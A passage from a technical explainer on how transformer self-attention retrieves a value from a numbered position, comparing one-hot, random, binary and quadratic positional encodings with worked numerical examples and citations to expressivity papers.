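# Index lookup in transformers: retrieving a value from a named position with self-attention

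## What an index lookup is and how attention carries it out

An index lookup reads the value at a numbered position in a sequence, as the expression `array[index]` does in a programming language. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, has no such instruction, but it can perform the lookup with self-attention, a mechanism that lets each position in the input take a weighted average of information from the other positions. In a self-attention layer that performs an index lookup, each position holds the number of the position to read, puts its attention weight on that position, and copies the value from it.

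Researchers first needed the operation for proofs about what transformers can compute. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) showed that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. At one point in the proof, the network attends directly to a computed position and copies the symbol there. The journal version, *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), called its choice of attention "crucial" because it simulates "accessing" specific positions. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) made this step a separate task, called Index Lookup. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collected four ways of building it in a single notation.

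### Tokens, vectors and the attention formula

A transformer's input is a sequence of $n$ tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, digits or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a position, numbered from 1 to $n$. The network represents the token at position $i$ by a vector $\mathbf{x}_i$, a list of numbers whose length is the network's width.

A self-attention layer multiplies each vector by three matrices. Training normally sets their entries, but theorists can also choose them by hand, and most of what we know about index lookup comes from matrices built this way.

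$$\mathbf{q}_i = W_Q\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \mathbf{k}_i = W_K\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \mathbf{v}_i = W_V\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

These are the query, the key and the value of position $i$. The query is matched against other positions' keys, the key is matched against their queries, and the value is the information that position $i$ supplies. The layer uses the same three matrices at every position, so it cannot contain a special rule for position 3. Anything that distinguishes position 3 must be in that position's vector.

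The attention score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, that is, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The softmax function turns the scores seen from position $i$ into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The output $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$s_{ij} = \mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}\right)}{\sum_{l}\exp\left(s_{il}/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}\right)}, \qquad \mathbf{c}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

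Here $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and, with it, the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$. Its model had $d_{\text{key}} = 64$, so the scores were divided by 8. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{key}}$, so vectors with more coordinates tend to produce scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small, which would slow training. The division is harmless in a layer with hand-written matrices, since multiplying $W_Q$ by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$ cancels it. From here on, all scores and score differences are computed from raw dot products, before the division.

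After attention, the layer adds $\mathbf{c}_i$ to $\mathbf{x}_i$ and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so any lookup has to happen there. Real models run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, but a lookup needs only one. Each head has its own three matrices.

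Shuffling the keys and values in the same way does not change the attention result for any query, as Pérez and colleagues pointed out in 2019. A transformer with attention alone therefore cannot distinguish *abab* from *aabb*, nor can it look up the value at "position 3". The usual remedy is a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the position and that the network adds to the vector of the token at that position.

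Most language models also apply a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model generates text from left to right, and during training the mask keeps it from copying the words it should predict. The mask replaces $s_{ij}$ with minus infinity whenever $j > i$. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so later positions get no weight. Theorists sometimes prefer a strict mask, which also hides the current position.

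### The task

In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues state the task as follows. Each position $i$ holds an index $q_i$ (an ordinary number between 1 and $n$, not to be confused with the query vector $\mathbf{q}_i$), its own number $i$, and a value $v_i$. The layer must produce, at every position at once, the value that stands at the target position, the one that the index names:

$$\big((q_1,1,v_1),\ (q_2,2,v_2),\ \dots,\ (q_n,n,v_n)\big)\ \longmapsto\ \big(v_{q_1}, v_{q_2}, \dots, v_{q_n}\big)$$

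Take four positions with values (7, 2, 9, 4) and indices (3, 1, 4, 4). The correct output is (9, 7, 4, 4).

| Position | Value | Index | Correct output | With a causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 | forbidden: position 3 lies ahead |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | allowed |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 | forbidden: position 4 lies ahead |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | allowed: the position reads itself |

The indices need not all differ. Positions 3 and 4 both read from position 4, and no position reads the 2.

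A simpler version has a single index at the end of the input. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' formulation, the network receives a sequence of symbols $s_1, \dots, s_N$, possibly with repetitions, followed by a number $p$, and must output $s_p$ at the last position. Outputs at other positions are ignored. For example, the input 7, 2, 9, 4 followed by the index 3 should give 9. Later theoretical work often restricts the symbols to bits, and the task in both *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) and *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) is to output one bit of a string. This can be read as evaluating a function, where the string is a table of the function's outputs and the index is the argument. The version with an index at every position evaluates the same function $n$ times in parallel.

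The hand-built solutions mostly share one plan. Write $\mathbf{p}(j)$ for the encoding of the number $j$, and let the vector at position $i$ contain $\mathbf{p}(q_i)$, $\mathbf{p}(i)$ and $v_i$ in separate coordinates. Then $W_Q$ picks out the encoded index, $W_K$ picks out the encoded position, and $W_V$ picks out the value. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \mathbf{p}(q_i)\cdot\mathbf{p}(j),$$

and the layer does its job if this number is larger at $j = q_i$ than anywhere else.

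That condition is less innocent than it looks. The obvious encoding of the number $j$ is $j$ itself, and it fails. Position 1 in the example holds the index 3, so its scores for positions 1 to 4 would be 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the highest belongs to position 4, not position 3. A dot product rewards large keys as well as matching ones. With this encoding every position would favour position 4, whatever its index, and even the sharpest attention would return (4, 4, 4, 4). Suppose instead that the encoding gives a score of 1 at the target position and 0 elsewhere, as one-hot vectors do. The four rows of scores are then

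$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and in each row the highest score marks the right place. It remains to turn that score into a weight of 1.

### Soft attention, hard attention and ties

Softmax instead gives every visible position some weight, because an exponential is never zero. The target position therefore gets a weight below 1 unless it is the only one visible. Attention with softmax weights is called soft attention. Applied directly to the first row above, softmax gives the target position a weight of about 0.48 and each of the others about 0.17, so the output is 6.55 instead of 9. Lowering the temperature, the number that divides the scores before the softmax, brings the output closer to 9.

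Soft attention spreads its weight across positions, which suits translation, where one word may correspond loosely to several others. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, describe a tension between this and discrete tasks such as arithmetic, logic or running a program, where an answer is right or wrong and a blend of several values is useless. For these tasks, theorists have often replaced the softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position.

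The definition of hard attention must specify what happens when two or more positions share the highest score. Leftmost-hard attention selects the first of these positions, and rightmost-hard attention selects the last. Both are called unique-hard attention because a single position gets all the weight. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among the tied positions. With scores (5, 2, 5, 1) and values (7, 2, 9, 4), leftmost-hard attention returns 7, rightmost-hard attention returns 9, and average-hard attention returns 8.

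The names have caused some confusion. In 2019, Pérez and colleagues used "hard attention" for the average rule, and in 2020 Michael Hahn used it for the leftmost rule. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) distinguished "unique" hard attention, which breaks ties to the left, from "averaging" hard attention. Some authors call the average rule "saturated attention".

The choice of tie-breaking rule can change what a network can compute. Under a strict causal mask with all scores equal, the rightmost rule selects the position immediately before the current one, while the leftmost rule always selects position 1. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) proves that, among causally masked transformers with finite precision and no positional encodings, those limited to the leftmost rule are strictly weaker than those with the rightmost rule. Under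 the same conditions, transformers with soft attention are exactly as powerful as those limited to the leftmost rule.

For an index lookup the choice makes no difference, provided that the encoding meets the condition above. If exactly one position $j^*$ has the highest score, it is both the first and the last of the highest-scoring positions, and an equal split among one position gives it everything. All three rules then assign weight 1 to $j^*$ and 0 to the rest, and the weighted sum collapses:

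$$\mathbf{c}_i = 1\cdot\mathbf{v}_{j^*} + \sum_{j\neq j^*} 0\cdot\mathbf{v}_j = \mathbf{v}_{j^*}$$

The copy is exact and needs no rounding afterwards. On the score matrix above, each of the rules returns (9, 7, 4, 4). A lookup proved correct under one rule is therefore correct under the others, which is useful because different papers assume different rules.

The score gap is the difference between the highest score and the next highest. It is 1 in every row of the matrix. The gap of a whole construction is the smallest gap at any position of any input, up to the maximum length $N$ the construction has to handle. In exact arithmetic, hard attention selects the target position whether the gap is one millionth or 1. Under soft attention the size of the gap matters, because the ratio between the target position's weight and the next highest weight is the exponential of the gap (after any scaling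 the layer applies). Two constructions that are both correct under hard attention can therefore differ widely in how well they work with softmax.

### What the causal mask takes away

The mask leaves two of the four reads in the example intact. Position 2 reads from the earlier position 1, and position 4 reads from itself, which the ordinary mask permits. A strict mask would forbid position 4 from reading itself, but its own value would still be available because the layer adds its output to the vector already there.

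Position 1 can attend only to itself, so it gets weight 1 even under soft attention, and the output is 7 instead of the correct 9. Position 3 can attend to positions 1 to 3, but its target is position 4, so all three visible scores are 0. Here the tie rules give different outputs: leftmost gives 7, rightmost 9, and average 6. With the mask in place, the output at position 3 does not depend on the value at position 4. Since that value could be anything, no layer, whatever its matrices, can get it right on every input.

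When the single index comes at the end, every possible target comes before it, so the mask doesn't stop the index token from attending to any of them. This gives theorists who study masked transformers good reason to favour that version. If the index comes first, its token can't attend to any of the symbols, and the model has to produce the answer at a later token.

### Lookup by content

Attention can also retrieve a value by matching a token's content instead of its position. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) describes such a content lookup as finding the position with $a_i = a$ among pairs $(a_i, b_i)$ and returning $b_i$. The mechanism is the same as before, except that the keys come from the tokens. When each pair occupies a single position, the lookup needs no positional encoding, and *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*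 (2025) uses none in that case.

Lookup by position and lookup by content can give the same answer on a single input. In the sequence 7, 2, 9, 4, the questions "what stands at position 3?" and "what follows the 2?" both have the answer 9. If the sequence is rearranged to 2, 9, 7, 4, the first answer becomes 7, while the second is still 9. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) bases its definitions on this kind of rearrangement. A head is positional if its attention weights stay where they are when the tokens change places, and symbolic if the weights move with the tokens. The paper's positional task is also a lookup by position, but it uses relative addresses instead of absolute ones. The number at a position counts steps backwards, so position 4 would hold a 3, not a 1, to read position 1.

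Once every token carries its own index, an index lookup is formally a content lookup in which the content is the index. The 2026 paper on hybrid attention uses this to compose two permutations $\sigma$ and $\tau$. To compute $\sigma(\tau(i))$, its retrieval head attends to the unique position $j$ with $j = \tau(i)$ and returns $\sigma(j)$.

Lookup by position still differs from lookup by content because position numbers never repeat, while tokens can. A suitable position encoding therefore yields a single highest score on every input, but a search for a word that occurs five times produces a five-way tie unless something else in the scores breaks it. The guarantee for the retrieval head therefore covers only the case in which exactly one position matches. Induction heads, a form of content lookup that researchers have observed in trained language models, have the same problem. An induction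 head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. If there are several earlier occurrences, the correct answer in the common version of the task follows the most recent one, which is equivalent to breaking ties in favor of the rightmost match.

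## Positional encodings that widen with the sequence: one-hot, random and binary

### One coordinate per position

The simplest encoding that gives the correct position the highest score assigns each position its own coordinate. The number $j$ becomes the one-hot vector $\mathbf{e}_j$, with a 1 in coordinate $j$ and 0 in the other $N-1$. The dot product of $\mathbf{e}_j$ with itself is 1, and its dot product with any other one-hot vector is 0 because their 1s are in different coordinates.

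In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues line up the encoded index, the encoded position and the value in a single vector of $2N+1$ coordinates. Each matrix copies one block and drops the other two:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I_N & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I_N & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $I_N$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a block as it is. In the example with values (7, 2, 9, 4) and indices (3, 1, 4, 4), position 1 holds the index 3 and the value 7, so its vector is

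$$\mathbf{x}_1 = (\,0,0,1,0 \;\mid\; 1,0,0,0 \;\mid\; 7\,).$$

Multiplying it by the three matrices gives the query (0, 0, 1, 0), the key (1, 0, 0, 0) and the value 7. The keys of positions 1 to 4 are the four one-hot vectors in order, so position 1's scores are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The other three positions work the same way, and the four rows of scores form the matrix given earlier, with a 1 at each target and 0 elsewhere. Hard attention then returns (9, 7, 4, 4).

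The layer adds its output to the existing vector, so adding a retrieved 9 to the coordinate that holds position 1's own 7 gives 16. To keep the 9 intact, the layer needs a spare coordinate for the answer or a feed-forward step that subtracts the old value.

The drawback of this encoding is its width. For 1,024 positions, each vector has 2,049 coordinates, and $W_Q$ alone has about 2.1 million entries, of which only 1,024 are nonzero. For a million positions, each vector would have more than two million coordinates. The encoding also cannot represent positions beyond $N$, because they have no coordinate.

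### Random signs

An $m$-dimensional space holds at most $m$ vectors at right angles to one another, so one-hot encodings can't be made narrower if the scores between different positions must be exactly 0. But the lookup only requires the target to score higher than every other position, preferably by a clear margin. Theorem 1 of Bhattamishra and colleagues relies on this. It gives each number $j$ up to $N$ a vector $\mathcal{T}(j)$ whose dot product is at least 3/4 with itself and at most 1/4 with any of the others, and the number of dimensions grows only as $\log N$.

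Such vectors can be generated by setting each of the $m$ coordinates independently to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ with equal probability. A vector's dot product with itself is then exactly 1, which exceeds the 3/4 required by the theorem, so the score gap is at least 3/4 rather than the 1/2 guaranteed by the two thresholds. The dot product of two different vectors is the number of coordinates where their signs agree minus the number where they differ, all divided by $m$. It is 0 on average, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

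Some pair among the $N$ vectors might still come out badly, and the proof has to exclude that. It does so in two steps. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, limits the chance of trouble for any one pair:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\mathcal{T}(i)\cdot\mathcal{T}(j)| \ge \epsilon\,\big] \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\,\epsilon^2}{4}\right)$$

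There are fewer than $N^2$ pairs, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $N^2$ times the bound for a single pair. Setting $m = (8/\epsilon^2)\ln(2N)$ reduces this product to 1/2. At least half of all draws therefore succeed, which proves that a suitable set exists. Here $m$ grows logarithmically with $N$ because the number of pairs grows as $N^2$, while each added dimension shrinks the single-pair bound by a fixed proportion. Doubling $N$ quadruples the number of pairs, and with $\epsilon = 1/4$, about 89 more dimensions are enough to offset this for any $N$.

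The constants are less flattering than the growth rate. Yang and colleagues give the formula

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{12k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln(2N) \right\rceil,$$

where $k$ sets the permitted chance of failure at $1/N^k$. With $k=1$ and $\epsilon=1/4$ this comes to 1,464 dimensions for $N = 1{,}024$. One-hot vectors need 1,024, and their scores are perfect. The formula starts to save space only beyond about 1,540 positions. For a million positions, though, it gives 2,786, and the saving is enormous.

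Part of the excess comes from a stricter requirement. The formula limits failure to one draw in 1,024, whereas Bhattamishra and colleagues accept one in two and need only 976 dimensions. The rest comes from using a looser bound than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality in its usual form has $m\epsilon^2/2$ in the exponent, and only $N(N-1)/2$ of the pairs are distinct. With both corrections, 444 dimensions are enough to guarantee that a suitable set exists for 1,024 positions. The method therefore needs fewer dimensions than one-hot vectors at that length, but the saving is much smaller than the factor of a hundred that "width $O(\log N)$" might suggest.

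### The lookup of Theorem 1

Bhattamishra and colleagues use these vectors for the version of the task with a single index at the end. The token that names the number $p$ carries $\mathcal{T}(p)$, the very vector that marks position $p$. Each symbol $s_i$ enters as a string of bits $\rho(s_i)$, and the vectors have three blocks:

$$\text{symbol: } \big(\rho(s_i),\ \mathbf{0},\ \mathcal{T}(i)\big), \qquad \text{index: } \big(\mathbf{0},\ \mathcal{T}(p),\ \mathbf{0}\big)$$

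$W_Q$ selects the middle block and multiplies it by $\eta$, $W_K$ selects the last block, and $W_V$ selects the first. The target's score is then at least $3\eta/4$, and every other symbol's is at most $\eta/4$. The index token's key is all zeros, so its score for itself is 0. With soft attention, an $\eta$ that grows with $\log N$ is enough to put more than 3/4 of the weight on the target.

A weight of 3/4 sounds poor for an exact task. It suffices because the values are bits. Take the symbols 7, 2, 9, 4 in four-bit form, 0111, 0010, 1001 and 0100, with the index 3. Suppose the target gets a weight of 0.76 and each of the other four tokens, the index token included, gets 0.06. The attention output is

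$$(0.76,\ 0.12,\ 0.12,\ 0.82).$$

Each coordinate always comes out above 3/4 where the target has a 1 and below 1/4 where it has a 0. The feed-forward network rounds each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1 and recovers 1001, which is 9. If the values had entered as plain numbers, the same weights would have produced 7.62, which the network could not reliably round to 9 if 8 were also a possible answer.

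Storing $N$ random vectors in a table would take space proportional to $N$, so the model as a whole would no longer be small. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid the table by using a known procedure that replaces the random choices with a deterministic computation. It produces the $i$-th vector on demand, in polynomial time and with memory proportional to $\log N$. The resulting one-layer transformer has width and numerical precision of order $\log N$, which the paper contrasts with a much larger requirement for recurrent networks.

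### Binary numbers

A more obvious way to choose sign vectors is to write the position number in binary, with $+1$ for each 1 and $-1$ for each 0. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) encode positions this way in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, where they program a transformer by hand to run as a small computer. Ten coordinates cover 1,024 positions, and twenty cover a million. No encoding by signs can be shorter. For example, nine signs form only 512 patterns, too few for 1,024 positions.

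Let position $i$ have the code of $i-1$, so that position 1 is all minus signs. Two codes of $B$ bits that differ in $d$ places agree in $B-d$, and their dot product is

$$(B-d) - d = B - 2d.$$

With ten bits, position 1 scores 10 against itself. Position 2 has the same code except for the last sign, so nine coordinates contribute $+1$ and one contributes $-1$, for a score of 8. Any two distinct codes differ in at least one sign, so the gap between the highest score and the next is 2 for every $N$. Giannou and colleagues claim only a gap of 1, which is enough for their proof. Position 513 also scores 8 against position 1, since its code differs only in the first bit. The second-highest scores in a binary lookup therefore go to the positions whose codes differ from the target's by one bit, whether or not they are near it in the sequence.

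The matrices are the same as for one-hot vectors, with blocks of $\log_2 N$ coordinates instead of $N$. For the four-position example two bits are enough. The codes are $(-,-)$, $(-,+)$, $(+,-)$ and $(+,+)$, and the scores are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&-2&2&0\\ 2&0&0&-2\\ -2&0&0&2\\ -2&0&0&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The highest entry in each row stands in the same column as before, so hard attention again returns (9, 7, 4, 4).

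The minus signs are essential because, with plain zeros and ones, the code 01 has dot product 1 with both itself and 11, and the code 00 has dot product 0 with every code. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) also uses signed codes, and appends a $-1$ to the key and a 1 to the query for every bit. The score is then $-2d$, where $d$ is the number of bits that differ, so it is 0 at the target and $-2$ or lower elsewhere, however many bits the code has.

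In Giannou and colleagues' read operation, one column of the input serves as a scratchpad and holds a pointer, the binary code of the memory column to read. They use the same matrix for queries and keys, so the pointer matches itself as well as its target, and attention splits evenly between the two. If the scratchpad holds 5 and the target holds 9, attention returns their average, 7. The feed-forward network then recovers the target's value by doubling the result and subtracting the scratchpad's old content, $2\cdot 7 - 5 = 9$. This works because softmax divides the weight equally on a tie, and it would fail under a rule that picks a single winner. Separate query and key matrices, as in the other constructions here, avoid the problem.

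### A target in the input and a target in the weights

The lookups so far all read the target position from the input. If the index at position 1 changes from 3 to 2, the same matrices return the value 2 instead of 9. Position 1 can also attend to position 3 because that target is fixed in the matrices, and the two cases look identical on a single input.

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, study transformers restricted to the second kind. Their queries and keys come from the positional encodings alone, and only the values depend on the data. Lemma B.3 of the paper shows how to build any pattern in which each position attends to exactly one other. Write the pattern as a matrix $\bar{A}$ with a single 1 in each row, use one-hot positions, let $W_K$ be the identity, and set

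$$W_Q = T\,(2\bar{A} - \mathbf{1}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix full of ones and $T$ a positive number. The score is $T$ at the chosen position and $-T$ at every other, a gap of $2T$. To reproduce the example, take its one-hot score matrix as $\bar{A}$:

$$W_Q = T\begin{pmatrix} -1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&-1\\ -1&-1&-1&1\\ -1&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a large enough $T$, this layer's output on the values (7, 2, 9, 4) is arbitrarily close to (9, 7, 4, 4). But the layer uses no indices, and would ignore them if the input held any. There are $4^4 = 256$ ways for four positions to choose one target each. Fixed attention needs a different $W_Q$ for each of them, while an index lookup, `array[index]`, handles all 256 with one set of matrices.

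The lemma relies on one-hot positions, which let $W_Q$ store the targets as a table with one row per position. A binary encoding is too small for such a table. In the two-bit code above, position 4 is the negative of position 1, so any matrix gives them opposite queries, and if position 4 attends to itself, position 1 must also attend to itself. An extra constant coordinate would relax this constraint, but at 1,024 positions $W_Q$ would still have only about a hundred entries to store 1,024 arbitrary targets. Back de Luca and colleagues accordingly note that the query and key dimension in their construction grows linearly with the number of positions.

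A construction in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) fixes its targets in the same way. Its query matrix makes the last of $M$ positions attend to one chosen earlier position and every other position attend to itself. The chosen position gets the weight $e^{\beta c}/(e^{\beta c}+M-1)$, where $c$ multiplies the scores and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. With $M=4$ and $\beta c=1$, that weight is 0.48, the same as plain softmax gave in the one-hot lookup, because the softmax calculation is the same in both cases.

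Fixed wiring is enough for a group of processors to sum a list or find its minimum, because who sends to whom depends on how the processors are numbered, not on the data. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that fixed patterns can also simulate communication whose destinations depend on the data, if the network has more layers. Each message includes its destination and passes through a fixed grid of exchanges, where local computation at each stage routes it. One round of communication among $N$ processors takes $2\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ layers, or 20 layers for 1,024 processors. In their experiments, transformers with positional attention generalized better than standard ones to data unlike the training data when the task could be solved by position alone. Both kinds did poorly on induction-head tasks, where the place to read depends on the content.

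### Choosing among the three

Doubling every query doubles every gap, so for a fair comparison the last column below gives the gaps after scaling all encodings to length 1.

| Encoding | Coordinates, $N$ = 1,024 | Coordinates, $N$ = 1,000,000 | Score gap | Gap at length 1, $N$ = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1,024 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Random signs, *Cookbook* formula | 1,464 | 2,786 | at least 0.75 | at least 0.75 |
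| Random signs, constant from Theorem 1 | 976 | 1,858 | at least 0.75 | at least 0.75 |
| Binary | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |

Binary encoding is a strong choice for a lookup with one target per position. With vectors scaled to length 1, the gap between the target's score and the next highest is smaller and keeps shrinking as the sequence grows, to 0.1 at a million positions, but multiplying the queries by a modest number compensates for this. Binary encoding also suits programs that calculate where to read next. Giannou and colleagues show that a feed-forward network with a single hidden layer can add two binary numbers, so a transformer can increase an index by one and look up the value at the new position.

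One-hot vectors make sense when $N$ is small, when the aim is to explain or check a construction by hand, or when the layer has to store an arbitrary fixed pattern.

Despite these figures, random vectors have an advantage when a position must read from several places at once. In the two-bit example, the codes of positions 1 and 4 add up to (0, 0), which scores 0 everywhere and selects nothing. The sum of two nearly orthogonal vectors, however, scores at least 3/4 at both of its targets and at most 1/2 at all other positions. Yang and colleagues list averaging over a small set of positions as one use of such vectors, along with comparing strings and finding nearest neighbours. One-hot vectors can also read from several positions, but they are far too wide for long sequences. In a proof about one-target lookup, where only the growth rate of the width matters, random vectors and binary codes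 work equally well.

The strongest argument for binary codes is that they tolerate rounding. Real models store numbers in 16 bits or fewer, and Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, build transformers that still work at such low precision. Binary position codes let them keep every coordinate at $-1$, 0 or 1. All raw scores are then whole numbers, so different scores are at least 1 apart, and a small feed-forward network can correct small errors in the coordinates. By their estimate, the 16-bit format bfloat16 suffices for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. They also show that models can obtain binary codes from rotary encodings, which many current language models use to rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position.

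The same paper trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on Sudokus. A six-layer model failed on the longest contexts. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This suggests that model size generally matters more than numerical precision, but it provides little evidence about positional encodings, which the experiment did not vary.

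A positional encoding needs some width if each coordinate holds only a few bits. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), which studies transformers that receive blank extra tokens to compute with, finds that their power depends little on the type of attention or the width, provided that each token has enough memory to tell the positions apart. Telling a million positions apart takes 20 bits, which can be stored in twenty one-bit coordinates, as in a binary code, or in a few very precise ones. In the fixed-width constructions that Brösamle and Eckstein compare with their own, the score gap shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

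## Positional encodings of fixed width: quadratic, layer-norm and angular

One-hot, random and binary encodings need more coordinates as sequences get longer. The quadratic, layer-norm and angular encodings use two or four coordinates at any length. They store the position in the values of those coordinates, so as the sequence grows, either the values get larger or the score gap gets smaller.

### The quadratic encoding

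Using the position number $j$ as its own encoding failed because the score $qj$ rises with $j$, whatever the index $q$. The quadratic encoding subtracts a penalty that rises faster. The query is $(q, 1)$ and the key is $(2j, -j^2)$, and completing the square shows where their dot product peaks:

$$s = 2qj - j^2 = q^2 - (j-q)^2$$

The term $q^2$ is the same for every key, so only the squared distance between $j$ and $q$ matters. This distance is 0 at the target and at least 1 at any other whole number. The target therefore scores $q^2$ and its immediate neighbours score $q^2-1$, a gap of 1 at any length.

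In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues credit this lookup to Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), whose positional encoding in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* includes both $j$ and $j^2$. The vector at position $i$ has five coordinates, $(q_i, 1, i, i^2, v_i)$, and the matrices are

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&2&0&0\\ 0&0&0&-1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

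In the example with values (7, 2, 9, 4) and indices (3, 1, 4, 4), position 1 has the vector (3, 1, 1, 1, 7). Its query is (3, 1), its key (2, −1) and its value 7. The four keys are (2, −1), (4, −4), (6, −9) and (8, −16), which gives the scores

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5&8&9&8\\ 1&0&-3&-8\\ 7&12&15&16\\ 7&12&15&16 \end{pmatrix}$$

The highest score in each row is at the target and equals the square of the index. Hard attention returns (9, 7, 4, 4).

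These matrices do not depend on the maximum length $N$, so a single layer works for sequences of every length, at least in exact arithmetic. A position $d$ steps from the target scores $d^2$ less than the target, so the second-highest score always belongs to a neighbour. Under soft attention, this quadratic drop keeps the total weight on distant positions small, even in a long sequence.

### Which rescalings are safe

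Multiplying a whole query by a positive number multiplies all its scores by that number, so their order stays the same and the gap changes by the same factor. Multiplying every key by the same positive number has the same effect.

This tolerance is useful because attention computes averages, not counts. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over the first $i$ positions, and the value is 1 where some condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The output is then the count divided by $i$. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues recover the count itself with a lookup. Apart from a constant multiplier, their query is $(q/i,\ 1/i)$, where $q$ is the count, and the value at position $j$ is the number $j$. The score is

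$$\frac{q^2-(j-q)^2}{i},$$

which still peaks at $j = q$, so the head returns $q$. The gap, however, has shrunk to $1/i$, or 0.001 at position 1,000. To make up for this, the construction lowers the temperature to $1/n$ or, in another version, multiplies every key by $n$.

The factor has to multiply the whole query. Position 3 in the example holds the index 4. Dividing only the index by 3 would turn its query into $(4/3,\ 1)$. The scores would then peak near 4/3, so position 1 would have the highest score instead of position 4.

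The factor must also be the same for every key. Dividing key $j$ by $j$ turns it into $(2, -j)$, and the score becomes $2q - j$, which is always highest at position 1. With the index 3, the four scores are 5, 4, 3 and 2. The scores in the other rows also decrease with position, so the layer returns (7, 7, 7, 7). The *Cookbook* allows "some factor" on either the query or the key, with $1/i$ and $1/n$ as examples. This is correct for $1/i$ on the query at position $i$ and for $1/n$ on all the keys of one input, but not for factors that differ between keys.

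### What the squares cost

The quadratic encoding keeps the gap constant, but its numbers grow large. At position 1,024 the encoding contains 1,048,576, and at position one million it contains $10^{12}$. The largest number in the 16-bit format float16 is 65,504, which the encoding exceeds from position 256 onward, since $256^2 = 65{,}536$.

Rounding causes trouble sooner than overflow does. A floating-point format holds a fixed number of significant bits, and beyond a certain size it skips some whole numbers. The format bfloat16 has a huge range but represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, which is $16^2$. It has no room for $17^2 = 289$ and rounds it to 288. A position that holds the index 16 then computes these scores for positions 16 and 17:

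$$2\cdot16\cdot16 - 256 = 256, \qquad 2\cdot16\cdot17 - 288 = 256$$

The gap of 1 has disappeared, so the two positions tie. In float16, the first such tie is between positions 46 and 47. Float32 represents every square exactly up to $4096^2 = 2^{24}$, and its first tie is between positions 4,096 and 4,097. Many current language models accept inputs far longer than 4,096 tokens.

For the small models they train, Kozachinskiy and colleagues encode position $i$ by $(i-1)/n$ and its square. Subtracting 1 from both the index and the position leaves their distance unchanged. Dividing by the length $n$ keeps both numbers from exceeding 1, but the difficulty is now the natural gap, which shrinks to $1/n^2$, or about 0.00024 for 64 positions.

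### The layer-norm hash

A lookup sometimes has to match one count against another. In Merrill and Sabharwal's motivating case, uniform attention computes the two counts at different positions and divides each by its position. A count of 3 becomes 0.3 at position 10 and 0.15 at position 20. When these fractions serve as keys, their denominators differ, and the quadratic encoding does not work under this kind of rescaling.

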